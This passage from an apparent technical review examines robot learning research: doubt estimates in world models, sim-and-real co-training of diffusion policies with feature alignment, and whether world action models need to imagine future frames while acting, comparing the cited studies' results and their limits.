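An agent can also estimate the reliability of its predictions without a separate evaluator. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, changed the part of the world model that predicts the next latent state so that its output also indicates how much experience supports the prediction. If S is the amount of supporting evidence, the doubt about a step is

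u = W/(W + S),

where W is a constant. With W = 2, evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 1%, and evidence of 2 gives 50%. Training pushes the evidence down except where real transitions support it. A prediction can therefore be very specific and still have a high doubt, for example when the agent has never tried that action in that state.

Trust in a step is roughly 1 − u, where u is the doubt about that step, and it multiplies along a rollout. If three steps have doubts of 10%, 10% and 50%, trust falls to about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.41, and rewards beyond the third step count for 41% of their predicted size. If trust collapses, the agent abandons that course and chooses again. In one navigation test, this cut the number of steps to the goal from 362 to 190. In another test, the doubt signal gave warning before all 20 of a simulated robot's falls, while the usual measure of how spread out the predictions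 are gave warning of none. The navigation result is a single case study, but it shows that an agent can learn when to distrust imagination while using the same latent states for perception and prediction.

Several recent robot policies apply similar checks to world action models, which predict future images and actions together. *Bind-WAM* (2026) describes a robot that imagines the future only when it is unsure which object an instruction refers to. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) proposes generating several imagined futures and ranking them before the robot acts, partly by the model's own estimate of how plausible they are. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the imagined future with new camera images while the robot carries out its plan, and makes a new plan when the two diverge. On six real-world tasks, this method raised average success by 9.17% over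 a baseline and roughly halved completion time. For the block-pushing robot, such a check could detect that a block filled with lead had moved less than predicted, but the new plan would rely on the same world model, which would also overestimate how far the next push would move the block.

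## Robots trained on simulated and real data together

In sim-and-real co-training, people build the simulator, whereas Dreamer, AMPO and I2A learn their world models from data. A single policy learns by imitating simulated and real demonstrations together instead of learning from reward, and it does not use imagined experience while it acts. The simulator still has much the same role as a world model, since it supplies experience that is easier to collect than real experience and differs somewhat from it. Researchers have varied and measured feature alignment more closely here than in agents with learned world models, partly because they can use a second simulator in place of the real world and control exactly how the two sources differ.

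### Pushing a T-shaped block

In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a marked position. They trained over 40 policies for the real robot and tested them in more than 800 trials. They also trained 200 policies for a target simulator, which stood in for the real world, and tested those in more than 40,000 trials.

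All were diffusion policies, which generate short sequences of actions from random noise, much as DIAMOND generates frames. A person steered the arm to record the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The mixing ratio, w, is the chance that a training example comes from the real data.

| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best result with simulated data added |
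|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |

With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every tested mixture beat real data alone. Success fell abruptly as w approached zero, so even a small share of real data made a large difference. Mixing the data also worked better than training on simulated data and then real data. Lei and colleagues later found the same on three other tasks.

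In the target simulator, success rose as the number of simulated demonstrations grew towards 4,000, but it eventually levelled off, and only more real data raised this limit. Wei and colleagues suggest that simulated data mainly cover situations that the real demonstrations missed. To check this, they looked up the training examples most similar to one policy's actions on the real robot. Most were real. The simulated dataset was ten times larger, but three quarters of the examples used in training were real, which makes this result less surprising.

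They also measured how far the policies' predicted actions were from those in held-out demonstrations. With S simulated demonstrations and T from the target simulator, the mean squared error was roughly proportional to

S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587).

Doubling the number of simulated demonstrations cuts this error by 18%, and doubling the number from the target cuts it by 33%. Someone with 2,000 simulated demonstrations and 50 from the target would therefore reduce the error more by adding 50 from the target than by adding 2,000 simulated ones.

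### Physics, appearance and a useful difference

Wei and colleagues then altered the simulated data in several ways. Success was sensitive to changes in the block's centre of mass and in the task, and least sensitive to a constant shift in colours. The original simulator used simplified physics that ignored momentum. Replacing this with the target simulator's physics improved the policy by 15.5%.

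This comparison doesn't clearly show whether physics or appearance matters more, because it is hard to say how large a colour change is equivalent to moving a centre of mass by 3 cm. Pushing also depends heavily on physics, since nothing holds the block in place. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) cites a study of instruction-following robot policies in which realistic images mattered more than accurate contact physics. Those policies went from simulation to real robots without training on real data.

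Unexpectedly, the policy did slightly worse when the simulated images matched the target's images perfectly than when a small visual difference remained. In one further experiment, adding a label that identified the environment restored the lost performance. In another, where the two environments had the same physics, removing the visual difference improved the policy. The visual difference was evidently useful because it indicated which physics applied.

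Classifiers could tell simulated from real data with 100% accuracy using the real-robot policies' image features. They were still 74% to 93% accurate using the final layer before the action. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies needed the information. But networks can contain information they don't use, so the experiments with labels and matched physics are stronger evidence.

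### Disjoint, partly aligned and overlapping features

Lei and colleagues' weighting formula describes this trade-off more generally, with three regimes that depend on how close the two sets of features are.

Suppose the simulated block weighs 1 kg and needs a push of 5 newtons. The real block looks identical but weighs 2 kg and needs 10 newtons. There are few real demonstrations, and w is 0.1.

| Features | What the policy can learn from | Its push on the real block |
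|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Only the real demonstrations | 10 newtons where a real demonstration started nearby, unreliable elsewhere |
| Partly aligned | Simulated demonstrations for where to push, real ones for how hard | 10 newtons from many more positions |
| Overlapping | Both, with no sign of which applies | 5 newtons about 90% of the time, 10 newtons about 10% |

In the last row, simulated and real examples resemble the current scene equally, so their weights are 1 − w and w. A diffusion policy then picks one push or the other, rather than something in between. In the middle row, most features might describe the block's position the same way for both sources, while another marks the source.

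To test the idea, Lei and colleagues trained a small network on about 3,000 source examples and 30 target examples, and varied the distance between the two sets of inputs. At a moderate distance, the network made reasonable predictions even in regions where it had no target examples. Overlapping or widely separated inputs gave poor results regardless of the mixing ratio. Alignment explained about half of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio about a fifth.

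### Does alignment cause success?

Lei and colleagues then trained robot policies to fit a nut over a peg, hang up a mug and put a mug away in a drawer, using 50 target demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones for each task. Although the training included no alignment loss, simulated and target features moved closer together at intermediate mixing ratios. The policies also succeeded most often in that range, when the mixing ratio w was between about 0.016 and 0.3. For new datasets, Lei and colleagues suggest searching for w between the real share of the data and the square root of the ratio of real to simulated demonstrations, which are 0.016 and 0.13 here.

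The correlation between alignment and success was about 0.6 to 0.8 in most settings. This can't show that alignment caused the success, because the mixing ratio also varied. For instance, a policy trained with almost no real data would have poorly aligned features but would also do badly for other reasons.

A more direct test, run in simulators that differed in both appearance and physics, added a loss that pushed the features of the two sources apart. Success fell in all three tasks, from an average of 0.52 to 0.47, which suggests that alignment has a small causal effect. Even without the extra loss, a classifier could identify the source almost perfectly, so the loss probably lowered success by increasing the distance between the features rather than by adding information about their source.

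When only the physics differed, the correlation between alignment and success could turn negative. On the nut and drawer tasks, success was even lower than when appearance also differed. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that environments that look alike are harder for the policy to tell apart, as with the two blocks. But the classifier worked almost perfectly in this setting too, so the policy may have underused the information.

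They also varied alignment with an adversarial loss, which trains the encoder to fool a source classifier. Closer features were associated with higher success when this loss was absent or weak, but with lower success when it was strong. This fits the theoretical limit on invariant features and resembles AMPO's decline after too many alignment steps.

Features can also align as a by-product of training on diverse data. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes policies that learned from both robot data and videos of people. Their representations of the two were more alike when the robot data used in earlier training was more diverse, without any explicit alignment. Diversity may therefore improve both alignment and performance, which is another reason to be careful about inferring from a correlation between them that one causes the other.

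### Alignment and source labels on a real robot

Lei and colleagues compared several methods on a real robot. One used optimal transport, which pairs simulated samples with real ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, then trains the encoder to reduce that distance. Another was the adversarial method described above. A third attached a source label to the image features without aligning them. The last combined the label with adversarial alignment of the remaining features, which keeps the source available while making those features more similar across simulated and real data.

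The researchers omitted the label from a fifth of the training examples so the policy could also act without it. In one version of the combined method, each step of action generation averaged the predictions made with and without the label, which gave the simulated demonstrations more influence.

The policies trained with mixing ratios of 0.016, 0.1 and 0.3, and each faced 30 attempts per task. The published averages use the best ratio for each task. The last column below averages over all three ratios instead:

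| Method | Best ratio for each task | All ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 28% | – |
| Plain co-training | 51% | 39% |
| Optimal transport | 48% | 39% |
| Adversarial alignment | 48% | 38% |
| Source labels | 51% | 40% |
| Adversarial alignment and labels | 62% | 52% |
| The same, averaging predictions with and without the label | 70% | 54% |

Choosing the best ratio from the same trials inflates the scores. If a method's true success rate were 40% at every ratio, the best of three results would average about 48% by chance. The paper's text also gives the top score as about 74%, but the figures in its table work out to 70%.

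Across all ratios, neither alignment alone nor labels alone beat plain co-training by more than the margin of error. Combining them added 14 to 16 percentage points. This gain is too large to be explained by chance in the trials, though a second round of training might give a different result. Averaging the two predictions seems to matter much less in the last column, where its advantage shrinks from 8 points to 2.

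Another option is to limit which part of an action the simulated data can influence. In *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion policies settle the overall plan while the action is still very noisy and refine the details later. Their method therefore uses mismatched data only at noise levels where they agree with the good demonstrations. For the two blocks, the policy could learn which way to push from both simulated and real demonstrations, but how hard to push from real ones only. With a large collection of robot datasets, the method beat plain co-training by up to 33% on two real tasks. It also kept improving as the researchers added mismatched data, while co-training levelled off.

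### Pairing similar moments

Lei and colleagues took their version of optimal transport from *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), but left out part of the method. The original method pairs simulated and real samples using both their image features and the position of the robot's arm. This helps prevent left and right edges from being confused, which can happen when only the overall distributions are matched.

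The simulated data cover many situations that the real data don't, so the method lets samples go unmatched if they have no good partner. It also pairs demonstrations with similar arm movements before drawing samples from them, which makes the matches more sensible. In one of Cheng and colleagues' simulated tests, removing this pairing step badly hurt performance in situations without target demonstrations, while the full method did about as well as one that used perfectly matched pairs. Lei and colleagues left the step out, so the real-robot table above is not a fair test of the complete method.

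*EgoBridge* (2025) describes a similar method that replaces simulated demonstrations with recordings of people wearing camera glasses. In one task, a robot had to put a toy into a drawer and close it. The robot's own demonstrations covered three quarters of the drawers, while the recordings of people covered all of them. Success rates were:

| Method | Drawers in the robot's data | Drawers only in the human data |
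|---|---|---|
| Co-training without alignment | 22% | 0% |
| Optimal transport on features alone | 33% | 17% |
| Features paired by similar actions | 47% | 33% |

The last column is encouraging because the robot had to make movements it had never been shown on its own body. But the 33% success rate represents only four successes in 12 attempts, two at each of six drawers. The method also depends on good pairing. When the researchers compared actions with a simple distance that ignored differences in timing, success on familiar drawers fell below that of co-training without alignment.

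### Conditions missing from the real data

Cheng and colleagues tested their policies in real conditions that had appeared only in simulation, such as new starting positions and a new texture on a box. *BEACON* (Zhang, Qi and Yang, 2026) made a similar comparison on other tasks, with objects starting where no real demonstration had placed them. The comparison included maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two overall feature distributions, as an alignment loss. BEACON's own method weights each piece of simulated data, much as IAMPO re-weighted real transitions, instead of using an alignment loss. The weight tends to be lower when the simulated features lie far from the real ones.

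The table shows average scores on the real robots for policies that used camera images:

| Study | Method | Conditions in the real data | Conditions missing from the real data | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Co-training | 53% | 10% | 43 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Optimal transport | 73% | 40% | 33 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Co-training | 49% | 24% | 25 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MMD | 61% | 22% | 39 |
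| Zhang and colleagues | Optimal transport | 62% | 36% | 26 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Re-weighting | 79% | 56% | 23 |

In the study by Cheng and colleagues, optimal transport raised success rates by 20 percentage points in familiar conditions and 30 in unfamiliar ones, so it may have reduced the drop in success caused by the change in conditions. However, every success rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per task, and the 10-point difference between the gains could easily be chance. In the other study, optimal transport added 13 points in familiar conditions and 12 in unfamiliar ones, a general improvement with no sign that it made robots more resistant to the change.

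Cheng and colleagues also tested policies that used point clouds, which record the 3D positions of visible surfaces but not their colour. In conditions missing from the real data, optimal transport scored 67%, plain co-training 50%, and training on simulated data alone 48%, though the last had failed completely with camera images. Choosing an input that looks much the same in simulated and real data can evidently achieve some of the alignment.

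MMD improved performance in familiar conditions but not in new ones, even though it aligned features most closely. Zhang and colleagues measured the alignment in a block-stacking test between two simulators that differed only in appearance:

| Method | Feature distance | Errors in identifying the source | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 0.534 | 0% | 33% |
| MMD | 0.082 | 58% (guessing gives 50%) | 87% |
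| Optimal transport | 0.124 | 0% | 68% |
| Re-weighting | 0.168 | 13% | 89% |

Removing information about the source did little harm to MMD's performance here, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that a policy doesn't need this information if the physics is the same. On the real robot, where the physics also differed, MMD no longer outperformed optimal transport. The missing source information could be the reason, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the classifier on the real-robot policies. Implementation details also matter. In Cheng and colleagues' simulated tests with images, MMD scored 50% in familiar conditions, compared with 71% for plain co-training.

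These tests are closer to deployment shift than most experiments on world models, but the policies had usually been trained on the new conditions, in simulation or through human demonstrations. If the simulator can render black tables, alignment may help the block-pushing robot apply what it learned there to a real black table. It's less clear what happens when neither source includes a change. If somebody fills the real block with lead, the source label will still be "real", and the policy will push as hard as it learned to push the original block.

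## World action models: one network for seen frames, imagined frames and actions

A world action model is a video-generating network trained further on robot data. It predicts the next second or two of the robot's camera view and outputs the motor commands that go with those frames, using the same weights to process real and imagined frames. Unlike a policy co-trained on simulated and real demonstrations, it imagines the future while it acts. Robots running these models have done well in unfamiliar rooms, and during 2026 several groups tried to find out whether learning to predict video is enough to explain this or whether the robot also needs to imagine while it works.

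### From camera frames to actions

The main alternative to a world action model is a vision-language-action model, which starts from a network pretrained on images and text. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs actions without predicting frames. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that such pretraining teaches a robot what a shoelace is but not how to untie one, whereas video shows how things move.

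Their own world action model, NVIDIA's DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and repeats these steps:

1. A fixed image compressor turns up to 6.6 seconds of recent camera frames into latent codes.
2. The network adds slots for the next 1.6 seconds of frames and actions, and fills them with random noise.
3. It removes the noise from the frames and actions together, in several steps.
4. The robot carries out the actions.
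5. Codes of the new camera frames replace the generated ones in the network's memory.

The network learns a probability that splits into two factors:

p(frames, actions | past) = p(frames | past) · p(actions | past, frames).

The first factor is video prediction, and the second is inverse dynamics, or working out the action that leads from one scene to the next. DreamZero learns both with one set of weights. As in Dreamer 4, the compressor's weights are already fixed, so prediction errors don't change them.

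As in observational dropout, the real frames in step 5 keep prediction errors from building up. They also keep the network's inputs similar to those in training, where the past frames were always real. But a robot that has pushed a lead-filled block too weakly may do so again, unless the network can infer the block's weight from the frames in its memory.

Some designs give video and actions separate weights. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one transformer for video and another for actions, which exchange information through attention. Real and generated robot frames still go through the same video transformer.

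### What DreamZero was compared with

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings of people steering a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, in 22 places. They compared it with two versions each of two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. One version had no earlier robot training, and the other had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data. All then trained on the same 500 hours, with similar batch sizes and numbers of training steps.

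The tests took place in new rooms with new objects, and the scores give credit for partly completed tasks:

| Tasks | DreamZero | Best model with earlier robot training | Models without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks from the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near zero |
| Ten new tasks, such as ironing | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |

The reported more than twofold gain comes from these results. A separate DreamZero model, trained for a single-arm robot on the public DROID dataset, had a smaller lead. On 20 tasks with unfamiliar verbs, it scored 49%, against 31% and 33% for the other two models. It fully completed nine of 40 attempts, while they completed five and three.

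Earlier robot training can't explain DreamZero's lead, since the strongest competitors had more of it. Model size alone doesn't explain it either. In a shorter training run on easy pick-and-place tasks, a 14-billion-parameter DreamZero scored 50% and a 5-billion-parameter one 21%, while vision-language-action models of both sizes scored zero. However, DreamZero differed from these models both in predicting frames and in being pretrained on video rather than on images and text. Ye and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, because they didn't test a DreamZero that had learned to predict video but acted without imagining frames.

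The DreamZero paper found that most of the model's failures began with a faulty video, which the robot then followed accurately. An Imagination-Augmented Agent can learn to discount bad rollouts, but DreamZero's actions are trained to match its imagined frames.

### Learning to predict without imagining

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to generate future frames and actions together. The model blocks attention from the actions to the future frames, so the robot can skip generating those frames when it acts. Instead, the current image goes through the video network once, and a smaller action network uses the resulting features.

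They compared it with versions that imagine during use and one that never learned to predict video. All had the same architecture of about 6 billion parameters and started from the same pretrained video network. The figures are success rates on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (predicts video only in training) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
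| Generates video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Never trained to predict video on robot data | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Imagining frames during use made little difference, while dropping the video training lowered success by 4 to 8 points. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time. Imagining seemed to hurt performance on a few tasks. For example, Fast-WAM put a can in a basket in 70% of attempts, while the two versions that imagined frames succeeded in about a third. Fast-WAM was also faster, taking 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first.

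Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLAFlow*, also found that prediction can help without video generation. Training vision-language-action models to match features of future observations improved how well the models captured the results of actions.

But Yuan and colleagues' benchmark tests involved no real shift from the training conditions. RoboTwin includes scenes with random changes, as did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations. The results show that a robot can do without imagination in familiar conditions.

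### The same comparison under changed conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under several kinds of change. Their two main versions had the same pretrained video network, action network, training data and training budget, and differed only in whether the actions could use the future frames.

| Test on LIBERO tasks | Imagines during use | Doesn't imagine |
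|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed conditions, such as lighting or camera angle | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Familiar conditions, 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40–50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, after training on videos of them without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

The first row is consistent with Yuan and colleagues. In the second, the version that imagined dropped 30 points under the change and the other dropped 43, so imagination reduced the generalisation gap. Part of this may still be a general improvement in learning, because both versions were close to 100% in familiar conditions, which left little room for a difference. When the researchers made learning harder by cutting the number of demonstrations, imagination helped in familiar conditions too.

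For the last row, the researchers held out one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks at a time and trained only the video network on recordings of it. Both versions could learn from these videos how the tasks should unfold, but only one could use this knowledge to choose actions. Ye and colleagues had seen a similar benefit, but they didn't compare against a version that didn't imagine. In their study, 12 minutes of video of people doing new tasks raised DreamZero's score on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. In both studies, the video network had already seen the new tasks, just as Dreamer 4's world model had already seen the Nether.

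Zhou and colleagues also trained a real two-armed robot on four tasks, with 30 attempts per task. In familiar conditions, the version that imagined scored 87.0% and the version that didn't scored 87.6%. When the lighting, background or object layout changed, the version that imagined scored 68.3% and the other scored 25.2%. This is stronger evidence than the LIBERO scores that imagination can protect performance when conditions change, because neither version was near the maximum score in familiar conditions.

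### A future made of noise

The imagined frames didn't need to become recognisable to be useful. Zhou and colleagues stopped the model's video network after the first of its usual ten denoising steps, when the slots for future frames had held only noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass beat the version without imagination by 26 points under changed conditions and by 90 points on new tasks with video. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points in any test, and they slightly lowered success under changed conditions.

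A video network has to begin working out where things will go before it can draw them. The action network apparently needs this early computation, not the finished picture. The researchers then built Simple-WAM, which runs the video network once over pure noise. During training, they fill the future slots with pure noise half of the time and with a noisy version of the real future otherwise. Its success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks, were:

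| What changes | Full imagination | No imagination | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's starting position | 64.9% | 49.5% | 82.1% |
| Camera angle | 36.4% | 21.0% | 55.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 94.8% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Sensor noise | 54.8% | 46.7% | 74.2% |
| Background | 54.7% | 52.0% | 72.9% |
| Object layout | 78.6% | 63.7% | 83.4% |
| Lighting | 94.9% | 77.5% | 95.8% |
| Overall | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |

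The background row is the closest match to the block-pushing robot's black table, and full imagination helped by less than 3 points there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a strange image spoils the generated future, which can't happen when the future is left as noise. Simple-WAM was also trained differently, so its lead over full imagination doesn't come only from stopping early. It took 75 milliseconds per decision, compared with 287 for full imagination and 62 for no imagination.

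Extra slots alone don't explain the benefit. When the researchers filled the slots with zeros or learned vectors instead of noise, the average over three tests on one group of tasks fell from 94.2% to about 54%. As with the copy-model control for Imagination-Augmented Agents, extra computation without a useful prediction gave much worse results. The video network's pretraining used noisy frames throughout, but not zeros or learned vectors.

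### When noise is not enough

Two other studies found that a single pass over noise helps much less in some settings. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, built ForeWAM, which gives its action network the hidden features from one such pass. They also trained the video network to predict a latent action, a compact code for how the scene changes between two frames, which a separate network had extracted from the demonstrations. On LIBERO-Plus, they tested each addition alone and both together:

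| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | 53.6% |
| Latent-action training | 54.8% |
| Features of the noisy future | 58.5% |
| Both | 76.7% |

Noise slots alone added only 5 points in ForeWAM, compared with 26 in Simple-WAM, although both started from about 54%. ForeWAM is much smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters against about 6 billion, so its single pass may compute less about the future, but nobody has tested this. The gap could also arise because ForeWAM's action network never trained with features of the real future, not even noisy ones. This is probably not the main cause, because a version of Simple-WAM that trained only on pure noise still averaged 88.6% on the three tests where the standard version averaged 94.2%.

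On a real robot, ForeWAM succeeded in 40% of attempts with altered objects and Fast-WAM in 10%. Both did worse than π0 (60%) and π0.5 (45%), two vision-language-action models with extensive earlier robot training. π0.5 also scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus in Zhou and colleagues' tests, higher than any world action model they tested. Training on many robots can evidently make a model robust without imagined frames.

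The most recent study used more varied data. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, trained models on DROID, which contains 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes, and tested them in scenes they had never encountered. All the models below used the same pretrained video network and the same size of action network:

| What the actions depend on | Simulated scenes | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only (Fast-WAM) | 9.2% | 13.3% |
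| A fully generated future | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| One pass over random noise | Under 3% | not reported |
| One pass with matched noise (iWAM) | 91.7% | 85.0% |

The gap between the first two rows is very large. Fast-WAM often handled the wrong object or did not try again after missing a grasp. The policy in the second row learned video and actions in separate training stages, while Fast-WAM learned both at once. This difference does not seem to explain the gap, because Fast-WAM did even worse with separate stages.

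Kapoor and colleagues attribute the result in the third row to a mismatch during training. Suppose half of the demonstrations push a block around an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Random noise may lead the video network towards a future in which the arm goes left, while the demonstrated action goes right. Relying on the features then does little to help the action network learn the demonstrated action. Fully generating a future from the random noise didn't solve this, because that future could still show a different route from the demonstration. The policy in the second row learned from real futures and used generated ones only when it acted.

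The proposed method, iWAM, finds the noise that corresponds to each demonstration. Its video model turns each noise sample into one future by a reversible process, and iWAM learns to do this in one step in either direction. During training, it converts the real future to noise, runs the network once from that noise towards the future, and gives the resulting features to the action network. During use, it starts from random noise, because the robot then needs only one plausible future and the actions that fit it.

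In a separate test on altered LIBERO tasks, a pass over random noise worked as well as a fully generated future, as Zhou and colleagues had found, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Generated futures differed from the demonstrated ones more than ten times as much on DROID as on LIBERO, which made random noise far more likely to be misleading on DROID. Separate training stages also raised Fast-WAM's average on the altered LIBERO tasks from 44.5% to 51.3%. A model that generated a future but learned everything at once reached 51.6%, so on these tasks the training method can matter as much as whether the model imagines the future.

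*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models (2026)* proposes another shortcut, in which the robot imagines a sequence of latent actions instead of frames.

### What the actions use

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two pairs of models. In each pair, only one model could use the generated future to choose its actions. Access to the generated future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 and 14.9 points, close to Zhou and colleagues' 14 points. On RoboCasa-GR1, where the robot worked in familiar conditions, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points. The benchmarks also use different robots, so the contrast can't be attributed to the shift in conditions alone.

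They then altered the imagined future while a trained robot was acting. Mixing up to 50% noise into the future's content changed the actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. Swapping the order of its two parts lowered success by 6 to 11 points in familiar conditions and by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus. The actions evidently depended more on the order of events than on exact details, which is consistent with the success of noisy futures. The test also shows directly that the robot was using the imagined future, which a comparison of separately trained models can't do.

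Tang and colleagues also added video prediction to ordinary imitation in a different model, which raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 78.0% to 81.2%. Success rose about 13 points with new camera angles but did not improve when the robot's starting position or the layout changed. In familiar conditions, imitation alone did best, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that video training helped there. The studies used different base models and benchmarks, and they offer no direct way to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

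### MR.Q: prediction without planning

Outside robot imitation, *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for learning representations through prediction without using imagined experience. Its agent, MR.Q, encodes the current state and trains the encoder partly by predicting the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will end. As in CRAR, the prediction errors shape the features the value function uses. But MR.Q never plans or generates rollouts, so its policy acts only on encodings of real states.

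After 10 million steps of experience, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, an agent that plans with a world model, in all ten groups of simulated tasks. It also transferred better to new tasks. In a simpler test on two simulated robots, adding predictive features improved PPO, a standard model-free method, at all four network sizes.

These results show that an agent can do well without planning, but they don't show that MR.Q beat Newt because of prediction. TD3, the model-free method MR.Q is based on, matched or beat Newt in all four groups of tasks tested, even without an encoder or any predictive training, so Newt's weakness must have other causes as well. MR.Q beat TD3 in three of those groups, which is better evidence for predictive features, though removing the encoder changes the network as well as the training.

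MR.Q and the world action models also use prediction for different purposes. Newt's planner searches for high-return actions, so it can exploit errors in its world model. A world action model imitates demonstrations, and its imagined future mainly indicates how the task should proceed. MR.Q's success without planning is compatible with Fast-WAM's failure in the DROID scenes.

### Which pathways have been separated

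Zhou and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, since they held the data, model size and pretraining fixed and cut only the connection from the imagined future to the actions. Their results support imagining the future during use when conditions change, at least for models that start from a 5-billion-parameter video network and have no earlier robot training. They didn't vary object weight or surface friction, so their tests provide little evidence about cases such as a block filled with lead.

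In all of these world action models, the same video network processes real and imagined frames, including in the versions that don't imagine during use. Researchers could test whether this sharing helps by making two copies of the pretrained network, one for camera frames and one for future slots, and training them separately on the same robot data. Both copies would need to start from the pretrained weights, because the failure of zeros and learned vectors suggests that a new path without video pretraining would do badly for that reason alone, whether or not sharing helps.
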